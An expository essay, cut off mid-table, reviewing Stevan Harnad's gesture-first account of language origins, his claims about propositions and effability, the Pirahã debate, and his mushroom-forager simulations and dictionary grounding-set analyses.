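# Stevan Harnad on the origin of language and the power of propositions

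## The New York conference and the 1976 account of how gesture became speech

Stevan Harnad is a cognitive scientist who has written since the 1970s about how human language began and how words get their meaning. He holds that language began when people used their hands to mime things for one another, that these mimes gradually became arbitrary names, and that people then combined the names into statements that could be true or false. With such statements, one person could teach another a new kind of thing by describing it, which he thinks no other animal can do. He first published this account in 1976, while working in the psychiatry department of a New Jersey medical school, and later moved to the University of Southampton and the Université du Québec à Montréal.

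### Reopening the question

For about a century before that, most linguists had avoided the origin of language. The Linguistic Society of Paris dropped the topic from its agenda in 1866, and Trabant, in *New perspectives on an old academic question*, names only one prominent linguist, Hugo Schuchardt, who still addressed it afterward. Linguists of the day objected to the topic because they considered their field a historical science that worked from documents, and the first speakers left none. Kaplan (2021), in *‘Unravelling Babel’*, writes that linguists later dismissed attempts to reach back beyond about ten thousand years as speculation, on similar grounds.

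Interest in the origin of language revived in the late 1960s, in large part because of research with a chimpanzee. Earlier attempts to teach apes to speak had failed, but Beatrice and Allen Gardner taught the chimpanzee Washoe hand signs based on American Sign Language, and she used them in ways that looked symbolic. Gordon Hewes, partly inspired by the Gardners, made a strong case in a 1973 paper in *Current Anthropology* that humans first communicated symbolically by gesture, an eighteenth-century idea found in Condillac and Vico. Kendon (2016), in *Reflections on the “gesture-first” hypothesis of language origins*, counts that paper and the long discussion it drew as an important part of the revival.

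Two years later, in 1975, the New York Academy of Sciences held a large conference on the subject. Harnad organised it with Jane Lancaster and Horst Steklis, an anthropologist at Rutgers. Harnad, Steklis and Lancaster (1976) published the proceedings as *Origins and Evolution of Language and Speech*, volume 280 of the Academy's *Annals*. Among the contributors, Noam Chomsky and Jerrold Katz represented the new theoretical linguistics; David Premack, Duane Rumbaugh and Herbert Terrace worked on teaching symbols to apes; and Ursula Bellugi and William Stokoe studied sign language. Archaeologists, neurologists and a specialist in birdsong also contributed.

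The organisers devoted the opening session, "Formulating the Target", to saying what had evolved. Allott, in *The Origin of Language*, thought the speakers failed at this and got lost in technical definitions. At the same meeting, von Glasersfeld (1976), in *The Development of Language as Purposive Behavior*, complained that linguists had long equated language with speech. He used a talking mynah to show the difference: "no matter what the bird says, he is not telling us anything". The distinction matters for any theory that language began as gesture, because it allows that language might once have existed without speech.

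Harnad's exchange with Chomsky shows what he wanted from the meeting. Chomsky had described rules that all languages obey, although nobody learns them and logic does not require them. Harnad asked how language "got that way". Chomsky answered that one might as well ask the same of the heart, since language is an organ of the body like any other. Harnad (1976), in *Induction, evolution and accountability*, replied that organs have histories too. He argued that if an animal does not learn a trait by trial and error in its own lifetime, natural selection arrived at it by trial and error among the animal's ancestors, unless physics or logic dictates the trait. He added that anyone who appeals to physics or logic has to show the connection. Harnad seems to have the better argument, because biologists do ask how hearts came about, so Chomsky's comparison does not answer the question.

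Hewes said at the time that the conference might be a turning point, or that another two hundred years might pass before an academy of sciences took up the topic again. An academy did so after just over twenty years. Trabant records a Californian academy's conference in 1997 and one in Berlin in 1999, with numerous books in between. *From Sensorimotor Praxis and Pantomime to Symbolic Propositions* (Harnad, 2000) makes the more modest claim that the meeting "helped re-open" the question, which is probably about right, since Hewes's paper had already found an audience. Linguists were slow to follow. Kaplan notes that courses at the Linguistic Society of America's summer institutes largely left the subject out for the rest of the century.

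### Category, iconic, arbitrary, grounding

Harnad defines his terms most plainly in a later handbook chapter, *From Sensorimotor Categories and Pantomime to Grounded Symbols and Propositions*. He starts with the *category*, a kind of thing whose members call for the same response. Someone who has the category "dog" can tell dogs from cats and rocks, and knows how to respond to a dog. Objects, actions, properties and events all fall into categories. Even an individual dog, Fido, is a category, because a brain has to recognise the same animal near and far, asleep and running.

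A sign is *iconic* if it resembles what it stands for. Lifting an empty hand to the mouth and chewing is an iconic sign for eating. The English word "eat" is *arbitrary*. It neither looks nor sounds like eating, and English speakers understand it only because they share a convention.

*Grounding* is the connection between a word and what it refers to. Someone who knew no Chinese and tried to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would go from one meaningless definition to another without end. But a learner who already knew a few of the words, from seeing and handling the things they name, could work out others from the definitions. Harnad first wrote about the "symbol grounding problem" under that name in 1990, but the 1976 account already contains a partial answer to it, because a mimed action resembles its object and so is already connected to it.

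### The hands and the left hemisphere

In *From Hand to Mouth*, their contribution to the 1976 volume, Steklis and Harnad count as language only a system in which one can say anything that can be said in any human language. People produce language one piece after another, so they first ask which muscles an early primate could have used for long sequences of deliberate movement. The eyes and head are busy following the surroundings, and the face mostly expresses emotion. The voice is otherwise mostly free, but in other primates it too mainly expresses emotion and is far from what language would require. The limbs already act on objects and adjust to the result, but a four-footed animal needs them for walking.

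The scenario therefore begins with the freeing of the hands, and Steklis and Harnad name bipedalism as the start in their abstract. During the same period of primate evolution, the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, gained more control over the forelimbs. The neocortex allows finer control of the fingers and more learning than older brain regions, which run fixed, species-typical movements.

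Then one hand became more skilled than the other. Steklis and Harnad point to signs of handedness in the tools and weapons of *Australopithecus*, to stone tools from Choukoutien in China that mostly right-handed *Homo erectus* chipped, and to asymmetries in Neanderthal skulls. Chimpanzees also use tools, but in 1976 they appeared to have no consistent hand preference, and Steklis and Harnad inferred that their tool use is too simple to require specialisation.

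Since each half of the brain controls fine finger movements on the opposite side, a skilled right hand requires a skilled left hemisphere. Steklis and Harnad suppose that this hemisphere went on to coordinate both hands, and eventually to plan every kind of complicated movement sequence. As evidence, they cite the finding that talking interferes with tapping or balancing a dowel with the right hand but not the left, as one would expect if speech and right-handed skill use the same part of the brain. This is good evidence that the two skills overlap in modern brains, but it does not show which evolved first.

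### Tools, hunting and the two rooms

Steklis and Harnad rejected the view, held by several people at the time, that language came out of tool-making. They accept tools as an explanation of how the left hemisphere came to control skilled sequences, but not of why anyone had something to communicate. Neither hunting nor making tools is a verbal activity, they argue, and modern craftsmen are famous for skills they cannot put into words. The australopithecines did not do the elaborate big-game hunting that was supposed to need language. Steklis and Harnad grant that language and tool use both consist of planned sequences of movement, but so do many other activities, and they do not accept that the two share a mental mechanism. Harnad still argued against the tool-making theory in 2000, adding that animals with no capacity for language make and use simple tools. The 1976 paper does allow a weaker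 link, in that a creature clever enough to make the tools archaeologists have found was probably clever enough for language as well.

Steklis and Harnad replace the toolmaker with a thought experiment. Two creatures are in separate rooms, out of sight of each other, with the same familiar objects in the same places. A third party enters one room and moves something. The creature who saw this must signal what happened, without using imitation, so that the other can make the same move.

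Suppose each room holds a stone, a gourd and a basket, and the visitor puts the stone in the basket. The observer has to convey which object moved and where it went. A special signal meaning "stone in basket" would work only this once, because the visitor may next put the gourd behind the stone or turn the basket over. The rules allow any familiar object and any move, so no stock of ready-made signals could cover every case. Unlike someone chipping flint, the observer needs separate signs for objects and actions and a way to combine them, and because imitation is forbidden, the signs have to work by convention.

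Steklis and Harnad call the set-up an allegory, and they build up to it gradually from an easier version that still allows imitation. If it were meant literally, it would also rule out a gestural language, since creatures who cannot see each other cannot sign to each other.

### From mime to speech

In that easier version, the observer acts out the move. This is pantomime, and at first it is as long and detailed as the action it copies. Steklis and Harnad suggest that people would shorten it with repeated use. A point or a rough sketch of the movement would be enough, and in time the gesture would not need to resemble anything. This step has the best support of any in the scenario because researchers can watch it happen. Signers who lack a sign for something often invent a pictorial one, which stops depending on resemblance as others take it up. Adam Kendon, who rejects the gesture-first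 theory, accepts this observation.

Once people relied on such gestures to learn about things they could not see, a gesturer could mislead them, and the gesture had become a proposition, a claim that could be false. Steklis and Harnad thought the system would then spread quickly, because natural selection had only to favour a wish to communicate this way and people could learn the rest from one another. They suggested this might explain the sudden wealth of artefacts in the Upper Pleistocene. The left hemisphere, which already planned skilled movement, would have planned the signing as well. In support, they cited a report of a congenitally deaf man whose signing was affected by aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage.

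The voice came in late and may at first have only marked emphasis, as emotion led people to make sounds along with a gesture. But the gestures were arbitrary by then, so a sound could also help to tell two similar ones apart. As people came to depend on these sounds, the neocortex gained control of the voice, again on the left side, while emotional cries and music stayed mainly with the right hemisphere. In the last stage, speech carried the whole message and the gestures disappeared, apart from the hand movements people still make when they talk.

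### Would a gestural language turn into speech?

The final stages are the most disputed. Deaf communities have shown that a signed language can do everything a spoken one can, so a population that already had one would seem to have no reason to give it up. In a note to his handbook chapter, Harnad replies that signing is slower than speech, occupies the hands, and fails in the dark, at a distance and whenever something blocks the view. Once gestured propositions had proved useful, people could discover that the voice has none of these drawbacks, perhaps through sounds they were already making as they gestured.

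Kendon knows this list from other gesture-first authors and does not think any such list can answer the question. Natural selection modifies what a population already has, for uses it already makes of it, so it cannot favour a change for a benefit that nobody yet enjoys. Kendon also dislikes the word "switch", because our ancestors never had a finished sign language and a finished spoken one to choose between. He points to how much of the human body and brain is specialised for producing and hearing speech. This specialisation must have taken a very long time to evolve, so the voice was probably involved from early on.

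The first half of this objection is less of a problem for the 1976 version than for some others. In Steklis and Harnad's account, the voice comes in as a side effect and then takes on small tasks, rather than replacing gesture all at once. Each task is useful immediately, such as a grunt that tells two gestures apart at dusk. The second half is harder to answer. As Kendon notes, following Darwin, mammals already communicate with their voices, so any pressure towards better communication should have acted on the voice all along. Yet Steklis and Harnad bring the voice in only once the gestures are arbitrary. They say language started with the hands because primates already used their hands to act on things, whereas their normal use of the voice was far from anything language would demand.

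The order of their stages also suggests that the voice could not have done the miming, since it is added only once resemblance no longer matters. Kendon, however, collects evidence that voices can depict quite well, including the large class of Japanese words whose sound suggests their meaning. He thinks spoken words look arbitrary partly because spoken languages are so old. *Gesture is the primary modality for language creation*, by Fay, Walker and colleagues, reports two experiments on modern people and concludes in favor of gesture. But modern people have grown up with language, so their success with either medium is weak evidence about ancestors who had none.

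Michael Corballis, a psychologist who argues that language began as gesture, concedes that the evidence favours this view only "fairly marginally", and Kendon grants that he and Corballis do not disagree by much. Kendon also agrees that the ability to mimic made language possible. If Kendon is right that hand and voice developed together, Harnad's claim that the hands came first is wrong, but his steps from mime to arbitrary name to proposition can still stand, since they could have happened in both media at once.

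### Evidence revised since 1976

The paper's description of the primate voice is its most outdated evidence. Steklis and Harnad thought the voice was little more than an outlet for emotion, but Kendon reviews later work that found monkey and ape calls far more flexible. Squirrel monkeys have voluntary control of their lips and tongue, and geladas, a monkey related to baboons, smack their lips in a rhythm close to that of speech. Humans still appear to be the only primates with voluntary control of the larynx, so a weaker contrast between hand and voice still holds. The anatomy of the throat may never have been much of an obstacle to speech. According to Allott, Jan Wind told the 1975 conference that a human with a transplanted chimpanzee larynx could speak normally.

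Researchers have also come to doubt that handedness led to speech in the left hemisphere. Corballis (2003), in *Hand-to-hand combat, or mouth-to-mouth resuscitation?*, left open whether the two are linked in evolution and, if so, whether control of the voice might have moved to one side first, the reverse of the order proposed in 1976. Speakers' hand movements, which Steklis and Harnad regarded as a leftover, are closely integrated with what the speaker is saying, and Kendon takes this as a sign that gesture and speech evolved together. He also gives little weight to the signing apes, because they learn to use signs symbolically only in close and continuous contact with humans, and observers have not reliably seen apes use gestures of their own to depict or refer to things. Harnad's later chapter uses mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to performing an action and to seeing it,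 to explain how apes and humans imitate. Kendon cites Gregory Hickok's doubts that these cells have much to do with understanding others' actions.

Harnad changed his mind about fossils and artefacts. In 1976 he and Steklis drew on skull asymmetries, stone tools and the artefacts of the Upper Pleistocene. By 2000 he expected little help from the fossil record, because brains leave no trace that anyone has convincingly interpreted, and he wrote that "artifacts are just artifacts". This left the scenario without dates, and Harnad based his argument on what people can do with propositions that they cannot do with mime.

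## What a proposition adds to naming and pantomime

In the 1976 scenario, a mimed action gradually turns into an arbitrary sign. Harnad's later work is mostly about the next step, when people combined such signs into propositions. In a proposition, a speaker says something about a subject, so the proposition is either true or false. Harnad argues that a mimed action or a name on its own is neither true nor false, and that anyone who can make one proposition can make any other.

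### Likeness and truth

In 2000 Harnad illustrated the difference with a gesture and a shout. Suppose you cover your mouth and point to warn a friend that someone else is in the room. If your friend finds nobody there and accuses you of lying, you can answer that you only covered your mouth and pointed, and never said that anyone was there. If you shout "Fire" in a crowded theatre, you could claim that you were listing words that rhyme with "dire", but hardly anyone would believe you, because by convention the shout is short for "There is a fire in here". The full sentence would be even harder to explain away.

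Harnad admits this sounds legalistic. It depends on how plausibly someone can deny having made a claim, which is a matter of degree. A mime, however, can only resemble its object more or less closely, just as a bad drawing of a tree is a poor likeness but not false.

Many things are also very hard to mime. "I am going to die" is fairly easy, but "I am mortal" is not, and "all men are mortal" is harder still. An actor could show one creature dying, then a very different one, and hope that the audience sees what they have in common. To use that idea again in another message, the actor would need a sign for it. One of the death scenes would have to stand both for that death and for mortality in general, and its likeness to one particular death would no longer help. "Either/or" and "if/then" are hard to mime for similar reasons.

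Harnad compares this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man, Funes, who falls off a horse and afterwards cannot forget anything. Funes cannot see why people call a dog "Fido" in one position and still call it "Fido" a moment later in another, because he remembers every difference between the two sights. A person has to ignore most such differences to use a name, so Harnad points out that Borges should not have let Funes speak at all. But even a Funes without language would not survive a day, because every animal has to treat different things as the same kind in order to eat or find somewhere to sit. Abstraction must therefore be older than language. Language added a sign for each abstraction, and people could combine these signs.

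### From a name to a statement

A proposition such as "this is an apple" is either true or false, unlike the word "apple" alone. In his handbook chapter, Harnad illustrates the simplest propositions with two-part strings. "APPLE FRUIT" puts apples in the category of fruit, and "CAT ON-MAT" puts the cat among the things on a mat. His blog post *Propositional Placebo* contrasts "the crying baby", which only names something, with "the baby is crying", which makes a claim. A bare string such as "BABY CRYING" could be either. The signs alone would not show which one an early speaker meant, and the same difficulty arises with animals that combine signs.

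In *The Origin of Words*, Harnad (1996) conjectured that any assertion in any language can be restated as a claim about category membership. "Rabbits are white" means that members of the category "rabbits" are also members of "white things" (R ⊆ W). Someone who points and says "this is a rabbit" puts one thing, a, into the category "rabbits" (a ∈ R). For Harnad, this ties language to the sorting that animals already do, since a speaker can use familiar categories to describe a new one.

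This analysis can always accommodate relations between things, but only by moving the relation into the description of the category. "Ann is taller than Bob" puts Ann in the category of things taller than Bob (a ∈ {x : x is taller than b}), and nobody can understand "things taller than Bob" without already understanding "taller than". The conjecture therefore describes what a statement does, but not how speakers build the categories they need for it. Harnad suggests that either "all" or "some" may have to be innate, as negation may be, and leaves the details to others.

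Harnad treats questions and commands as assertions with special markers. Another post, *Propositionality* (2024), turns "We are going out now" into a question and then into a demand by changing only the punctuation. Treating questions as assertions goes a little too far, because a question is not true or false and so cannot be a proposition by his own definition. The philosopher Jerrold Katz made a safer claim. According to Enos's *Philosophy and Translatability* (2022), Katz held that questions and commands have a proposition as their meaning. That is enough for Harnad's purposes, because anyone who can ask whether we are going out should also be able to say that we are.

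### Can every language express everything?

Harnad's claim about the power of propositions builds on Katz's *effability* hypothesis, that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition. Katz also stated a weaker principle, *translatability*, which holds that for any sentence in one language, every other language has a sentence that can have the same meaning.

Steklis and Harnad based their 1976 definition of language on the weaker principle. Their test for a system of signs is whether someone with enough time could translate Plato's *Cratylus* into it. They suspected that this test was equivalent to effability, and by 2000 Harnad was calling the two logically equivalent. This is a mistake, because if the same thoughts were inexpressible in every language, all languages would still be translatable into one another, but effability would be false. Enos notes that Katz himself recognised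 this.

A missing word does not count against either principle, because speakers can coin one and define it. Katz gave this answer to W. V. Quine, who had imagined a jungle language with no ready translation for "neutrinos lack mass". Harnad likewise thinks one could teach quantum mechanics to an isolated Amazonian tribe, starting from the words they already have.

Grammar is a harder test. At the 1975 conference, the linguist Paul Kiparsky pointed out that some languages can compare things on only one dimension at a time. Their speakers can say that one building is wider than another, but supposedly not that a building is wider than it is tall. Steklis and Harnad replied that such a speaker could say that the degree to which the building is wide is greater than the degree to which it is tall, which compares one degree with another. They added that a visitor could explain to the speakers,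 in their own language, what their comparative cannot do, just as Kiparsky had explained it in English, and the speakers would understand at once.

The first reply deals with the example. The second is less convincing as a general defence, because it assumes the visitor can give the explanation in the other language, which is the point in dispute.

In *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024), Harnad writes that a single counterexample would refute effability and that nobody has yet found one. Many linguists would disagree. Edward Keenan argued that a good translation must take the same things for granted as the original, and he gave a Hebrew sentence that means roughly "this is the woman that I know the man that gave her the book". The Hebrew speaker takes it for granted that a man gave her the book. English grammar does not allow that construction, so Keenan's English version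 has to assert the gift outright. In *Universals in semantics* (2008), von Fintel and Matthewson find that Katz's translations do not solve the problem and conclude that the strongest form of translatability fails.

They also describe an example from Burushaski, a language of Pakistan that has one word for "sibling of the same sex" and another for "sibling of the opposite sex". A Burushaski storyteller can talk about the narrator's same-sex sibling and reveal only at the end that both are women. An English translator would have to write "brother" or "sister", or use "sibling" and probably give the surprise away.

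Von Fintel and Matthewson think a weaker principle is reasonable, namely that languages can express the same basic truth conditions even if they differ in what speakers take for granted. But they doubt that anyone can state it precisely. Harnad needs only a principle like this, because his argument is about what is true or false. He has also said since 1996 that translation is never exact, but speakers can make it as close as they like.

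This looser standard also helps with a mathematical objection to Katz. A language has infinitely many sentences, but there are even more real numbers, so not every fact about a real number can have its own sentence. Katz answered that he had promised a sentence for every proposition, not for every fact. Enos finds this odd, since it seems to make some facts about numbers unthinkable. Harnad can say instead that a speaker can give any number to as many decimal places as the listener wants.

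### Pirahã

The best-known challenge comes from Daniel Everett, a linguist who has studied the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon for decades. In *Cultural Constraints on Grammar in Pirahã* (2007), he argues that the language has no number words, no word for "all" and no recursion (by which he means building phrases inside other phrases). He attributes this to a cultural rule that speakers make statements only about what they, or someone alive in their lifetime, have experienced. He uses the term "Universal Translation Fallacy" for the belief that all languages translate fairly well into one another. If he is right, "all men are mortal" would be hard to say in Pirahã as well as hard to mime.

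In *Pirahã Exceptionality*, Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009) disputed Everett's analysis, noting that he had once translated a Pirahã word as "all" and now translated it as "big". Everett replied that he had learned more about the language since. His own examples suggest that speakers can often work around the gaps. For "we ate most of the fish", he gives a sentence literally saying that they ate a "bigness" of fish and left a "smallness". Von Fintel and Matthewson are not convinced that this differs in meaning from the English. To say that one of two men came, a speaker says that the first came, that the second came, and then "I don't know".

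The lack of recursion may matter less than the debate about it suggests. Everett quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who points out that a speaker can split a nested sentence in two and use a word like "that" to refer back, as in "She is coming. He said that." Everett also accepts that the Pirahã can think recursively. *Daniel Everett on Pirahã syntax* (2024) adds that linguists who compare grammars had long heard similar claims about other languages, and that those claims caused little controversy.

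Number is the more serious gap. Enos describes an experiment in which researchers showed Pirahã speakers ten objects and took them away one at a time. Some speakers used the supposed word for "one" when as many as six objects were left. Harnad would say that the Pirahã could coin number words whenever they wanted them. Enos also reports that Pirahã children who grow up with Brazilians learn ordinary Portuguese, so the gap does not come from a lack of ability. Everett, in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolfe*, rejects this kind of argument as a defence of recursion, because what people could learn does not change what their language is like. His objection has some force against the claim that every language, as it stands, can express everything, but much less against Harnad's claim that anyone who can state one thing can learn to state anything else.

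### One proposition or none

Harnad makes that claim most bluntly in *Tell One, Tell All* (2019), a post about Stella, a dog who presses buttons that play recorded words. Suppose Stella learns that her owner does not want the cat on the bed. She could learn to fetch the owner when the cat gets up there, or to press "cat", "on" and "bed". Harnad accepts that she would know where the cat was and would be deliberately telling the owner, in the everyday sense of "telling", but he denies that she would be saying that the cat is on the bed. He argues that if she could say and mean that, she could say and mean anything, which she plainly cannot.

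The argument is valid, but its soundness depends on the premise that anyone who can express one proposition can express them all. Harnad argues that this is so because subjects and predicates can be recombined without limit. Someone who understands "the cat is on the bed" and also knows the word "soft" can say that the bed is soft, and can define new words from old ones. He challenges anyone who disagrees to say what would prevent this.

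One answer, from Harnad's 1996 paper, is that a creature might have predication without negation, or without one of "all" and "some", if the missing element has to be innate. Such a creature could say that the cat is on the bed but not that every cat sleeps. Harnad has neither shown that any such creature existed nor ruled it out.

Derek Bickerton, a linguist who studied pidgins and creoles, thought our ancestors went through a similar stage, which he called protolanguage, when they strung words together without grammar, much as very young children do. Harnad says there is no such thing as a protolanguage, because a language that could express only some propositions would not be a language. Yet "APPLE FRUIT" looks like a protolanguage sentence. Harnad would have to say that anyone who meant it as a statement already had the full capacity for language and lacked only vocabulary and practice.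 Pidgins cannot settle the question, because most people who speak one already have a full language.

Animals combine signals, but Katz argued that this is not enough for language. Bees can produce endless new dances, but all of them are about where to find food. A chimpanzee who repeated "apple" to ask for more apples could also produce unlimited sentences, but they would express very little. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported in *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (2025) that bonobos combine calls so that one changes the meaning of another. This is closer to grammar, but "crying baby" also combines two words in this way without asserting anything. To meet Harnad's standard for language, the bonobos would have to use a combination to claim that something is true.

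The ethologist Vilmos Csányi put harder cases to Harnad. In one, a neighbour was visiting Csányi's house while his small dog waited at the gate. Csányi's dog Bukfenc, who had been going down to play with it, came back up, barked at the neighbour and led him to the gate. The small dog had gone home, and Csányi thought Bukfenc was reporting this. Harnad agrees about what Bukfenc knew and wanted, but says that it was Csányi who put the report into a sentence, because people cannot help putting what animals do into words.

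Harnad is probably right that such stories do not prove that dogs make statements. But his evidence that dogs make none is that no dog can talk about everything else. This shows that dogs lack a full human language, but it shows that Bukfenc made no statement only if one already accepts the all-or-nothing premise.

### How the first statement came about

Harnad was once less strict about this. In 1976, he and Steklis allowed that people might sign propositions and still be unable to translate everything that others can say. These people might have used their signs only in certain situations, or had no wish to go further. Harnad now rules out such limits, which he and Steklis already found arbitrary but did not rule out then.

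He also changed his mind about deception. In the 1976 account, a gesture became a proposition when it could be used to mislead, although Steklis and Harnad did not count an animal's hiding food as a proposition. In *Propositional Placebo*, Harnad accepts that a mime or a pose can be used to mislead deliberately without being a proposition. He cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's account of a female chimpanzee who invited a low-ranking male to mate while standing behind a barrier, so that the dominant male could see only her upper body. The later view is better, since animals can mislead without making a claim, and people can say false things by mistake. But it removes a test that an observer could apply, and Harnad has not replaced it with another for single acts.

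Harnad now thinks the first propositions were true by default and that lying came later. Statements could hardly have become useful for teaching unless listeners could rely on them, and he suggests they began within families, where people had little reason to deceive one another. He also traces gullibility and placebo effects to this early habit of trust, but offers no direct evidence for the connection.

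The hardest tension in Harnad's account is about how gradually pantomime gave way to propositions. In 2000 he wrote that there is no point at which pantomime ends and propositions take over, because one can always explain a single gesture as a learned cue. But he also holds that the power to make propositions is all or nothing. The two claims are compatible if the first is about what an observer can tell from a single act and the second is about what the person can do. An observer might be unable to say which gesture was the first statement even if there was one.

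Harnad still has to explain how the capacity for propositions evolved. In a 2022 course discussion, *Blondin Massé et al (2012) Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language*, he told students that language could not have appeared overnight and that the genetic changes must have built on one another. If people with only some of those changes could make a few propositions, partial language did exist. If they could make none, natural selection must have favoured the early changes for some other reason. Harnad could point to better learning or better mime, which would have been useful even without language, but he has not explained how either would lead to the first proposition.

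In the handbook chapter, Harnad admits that he has no compelling hypothesis about what turned pantomime into propositions, only a "Just-So Story" as plausible as anyone else's. In 2019 he named three things that other species might lack, without choosing between them: some specific cognitive ability, Universal Grammar (Chomsky's term for innate rules that all languages share), or motivation. By 2024 he doubted that the capacity was mainly a matter of syntax, which counts against Universal Grammar, and he was taking motivation seriously. Human babies babble, imitate speech and then learn names in a rush, and he compares this drive to the way ducklings follow their mother.

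Researchers have coaxed and rewarded apes for years, but Harnad says that none has ever produced a proposition. A lack of motivation would explain why apes seem clever enough for language and still do not use it. It would also fit the 1976 suggestion that natural selection had only to favour a wish to communicate in this way. But if apes lacked only the wish, one might expect training to have supplied it by now, unless rewards cannot replace whatever drives a human baby to talk.

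## Simulations, dictionaries and learning experiments

Harnad has no settled account of how the first proposition came about, but he has evidence about what propositions are useful for. He argues that people should learn a category better from a description (instruction) than by trial and error (induction), as long as they already know the words in the description.

In a 2010 talk in Montréal, *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language: From Show to Tell*, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues brought together computer simulations, brain recordings and an analysis of dictionaries. In the abstract, they stated as fact that language began when miming turned into strings of category names. In the abstract of the 2013 chapter with the same title, they began that sentence with "We conjecture". The change was right, because all of this evidence concerns what people can do with descriptions once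 they have them, and none of it is about miming.

### The mushroom world

In an earlier paper, also called *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002), Harnad uses toadstools to explain the advantage of learning through language. Someone who has to learn which mushrooms are safe by sampling them may starve or eat a poisonous one before finding out. But anyone who knows the words "mushroom", "white", "red" and "spots" only needs to hear that a toadstool is a white mushroom with red spots.

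Cangelosi and Harnad (2001), in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, tested the idea in a simulated grid of 20 by 20 squares with 40 mushrooms scattered over it. Each mushroom has or lacks each of five features. Foragers should eat mushrooms with black spots on top and mark the location of those with a dark stalk. If a mushroom has both features, more of the same kind will soon grow there, so a forager should eat it, mark its location and come back later. Foragers have to learn to ignore the other three features, which are irrelevant.

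Each forager is a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units whenever its output is wrong. Its input is the direction of the nearest mushroom, the mushroom's features and any call from another forager. Its output is a movement, an action and a call of its own. Each generation had 100 foragers, and the 20 most successful had five offspring each. The offspring started with slightly altered connections and inherited nothing their parents had learned. Cangelosi and Harnad ran the simulation for 200 generations, until the foragers were good at finding mushrooms and at learning to eat and mark the right ones. For the last ten generations they added a second stage of life, in which the foragers also had to learn when to return.

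By the second stage, a forager has learned by induction that mushrooms with black spots are "edible" and those with dark stalks are "markable". Mushrooms that are both belong to a third category, "returnable". A forager could learn this category by induction too, by going back to some mushrooms and not others until it found that the returnable ones have both black spots and a dark stalk. But a forager that understood the statement "returnable mushrooms are edible and markable" would know which mushrooms to go back to without this trial and error.

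In the second stage, Cangelosi and Harnad compared two groups. The "toilers" saw each mushroom's features and learned to return by trial and error. The "thieves" did not see the features and relied on calls. Over ten runs, the best thieves returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms and the best toilers to 44.1. When 50 of each competed to reproduce, the thieves took over the whole population in fewer than ten generations.

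### Whether hearsay can last

The mushroom world was meant to repair a flaw in an earlier simulation by Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi. In the earlier version, toilers learned for themselves which mushrooms were edible, while thieves ate whatever they heard a toiler call edible. The thieves soon took over. In 2000 Harnad argued that as toilers became rare, the thieves would hear fewer useful calls and begin to starve, because they had never learned what an edible mushroom looks like. The toilers would then recover, and the thieves would again have calls to follow. At best the two groups would rise and fall in turn, and if the toilers ever died out, the thieves would die with them.

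In Harnad's solution, everyone learns the basic categories by induction and uses hearsay only for combinations of them. A forager that can recognise edible and markable mushrooms by sight, and has once heard that returnable mushrooms are both, no longer needs other foragers to call. Its offspring don't need the calls either, as long as they learn the two basic categories for themselves and someone tells them the definition.

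The simulation did not really test this, however. The thieves never received a definition. They heard calls while they foraged, and the program kept supplying correct calls no matter how few toilers were left to inform them. The computer scientist Márk Jelasity also pointed out that the calls were easier to learn from, because a thief had three signals, all of them relevant, while a toiler had five features and had to discover that three were useless. In an e-mail reply, *Re: Cangelosi/Harnad Symbols*, Harnad (1999) accepted most of this and agreed that his hypothesis was "not adequately tested in this simulation".

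He still expected the thieves to win a fairer contest, though less easily. He cited separate simulations of what he calls grounding transfer, in which a network learns a new name from a combination of names it already connects to things it has seen. *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2002) gives the example of someone who has seen horses and stripes, reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then recognise the first zebra they meet. If networks can do this, the missing step is possible, but nobody had included it in the competition between thieves and toilers. A few months after his reply to Jelasity, Harnad nonetheless wrote that the mushroom simulations had shown the thieves' strategy to be stable, but the reply describes their results more accurately.

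Even a repaired version would leave a lot out. The calls are always honest, and there are plenty of mushrooms, so a forager loses nothing by telling others about them. Only one forager is in the world at a time. The only combination is a simple "and", which Cangelosi and Harnad built in, so the foragers do not have to evolve the ability to combine names. Simulations like this could explain why a population that already had descriptions would keep using them, but not how it came to have them.

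### How many words a reader needs first

The mushroom world has two basic categories and one derived from them. Harnad and his colleagues turned to dictionaries to find out how many basic categories a whole language needs. Take a dictionary with six entries:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| good | not bad |
| bad | not good |
| eat | what one does with food |
| food | good to eat |
| poison | bad to eat |
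| feast | much good food to eat |

The method counts only content words, so it ignores words and phrases such as "not", "much" and "what one does with". It treats the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. "Good" has arrows to "bad", "food" and "feast". "Poison" and "feast" have no outgoing arrows because they don't help define any word, so removing them makes no other word harder to learn. The four remaining words all help define something, so the removals stop there, and the kernel is {good, bad, eat, food}.

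A reader who knew none of these four words would go round in circles, from "good" to "bad" and back, or from "eat" to "food" and back. Knowing one word from each circle is enough to learn the rest. For example, someone who knows "good" and "eat" can look up "bad" and "food", and then "poison" and "feast". The dictionary therefore has four minimal grounding sets of two words each: "good" and "eat", "good" and "food", "bad" and "eat", and "bad" and "food".

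Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, put this in general terms. If U is the set of words a reader knows, one round of looking things up gives

R(U) = U ∪ {words whose definitions use only words in U}.

The reader repeats this until no new words turn up. If the reader then knows every word in the dictionary, U is a grounding set. They prove that U is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. If the reader starts with no word from some circle, the reader can never learn any of the words in it, because each one's definition uses another. If the reader knows a word in every circle, the unknown words form no circles among themselves, so at least one of them must have a definition the reader can already understand. Once the reader learns that word, the same is true of the remaining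 unknown words, so the reader can eventually learn them all.

Finding the kernel of a real dictionary is easy, but finding a smallest grounding set is hard, because no known method is fast for large networks in general. In his handbook chapter Harnad credits the 2008 work with a kernel of about 10% of the dictionary. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) has the same figure but no minimal grounding set, since the team had not yet managed to compute one. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, later did so for two small dictionaries and came close for two large ones:

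| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
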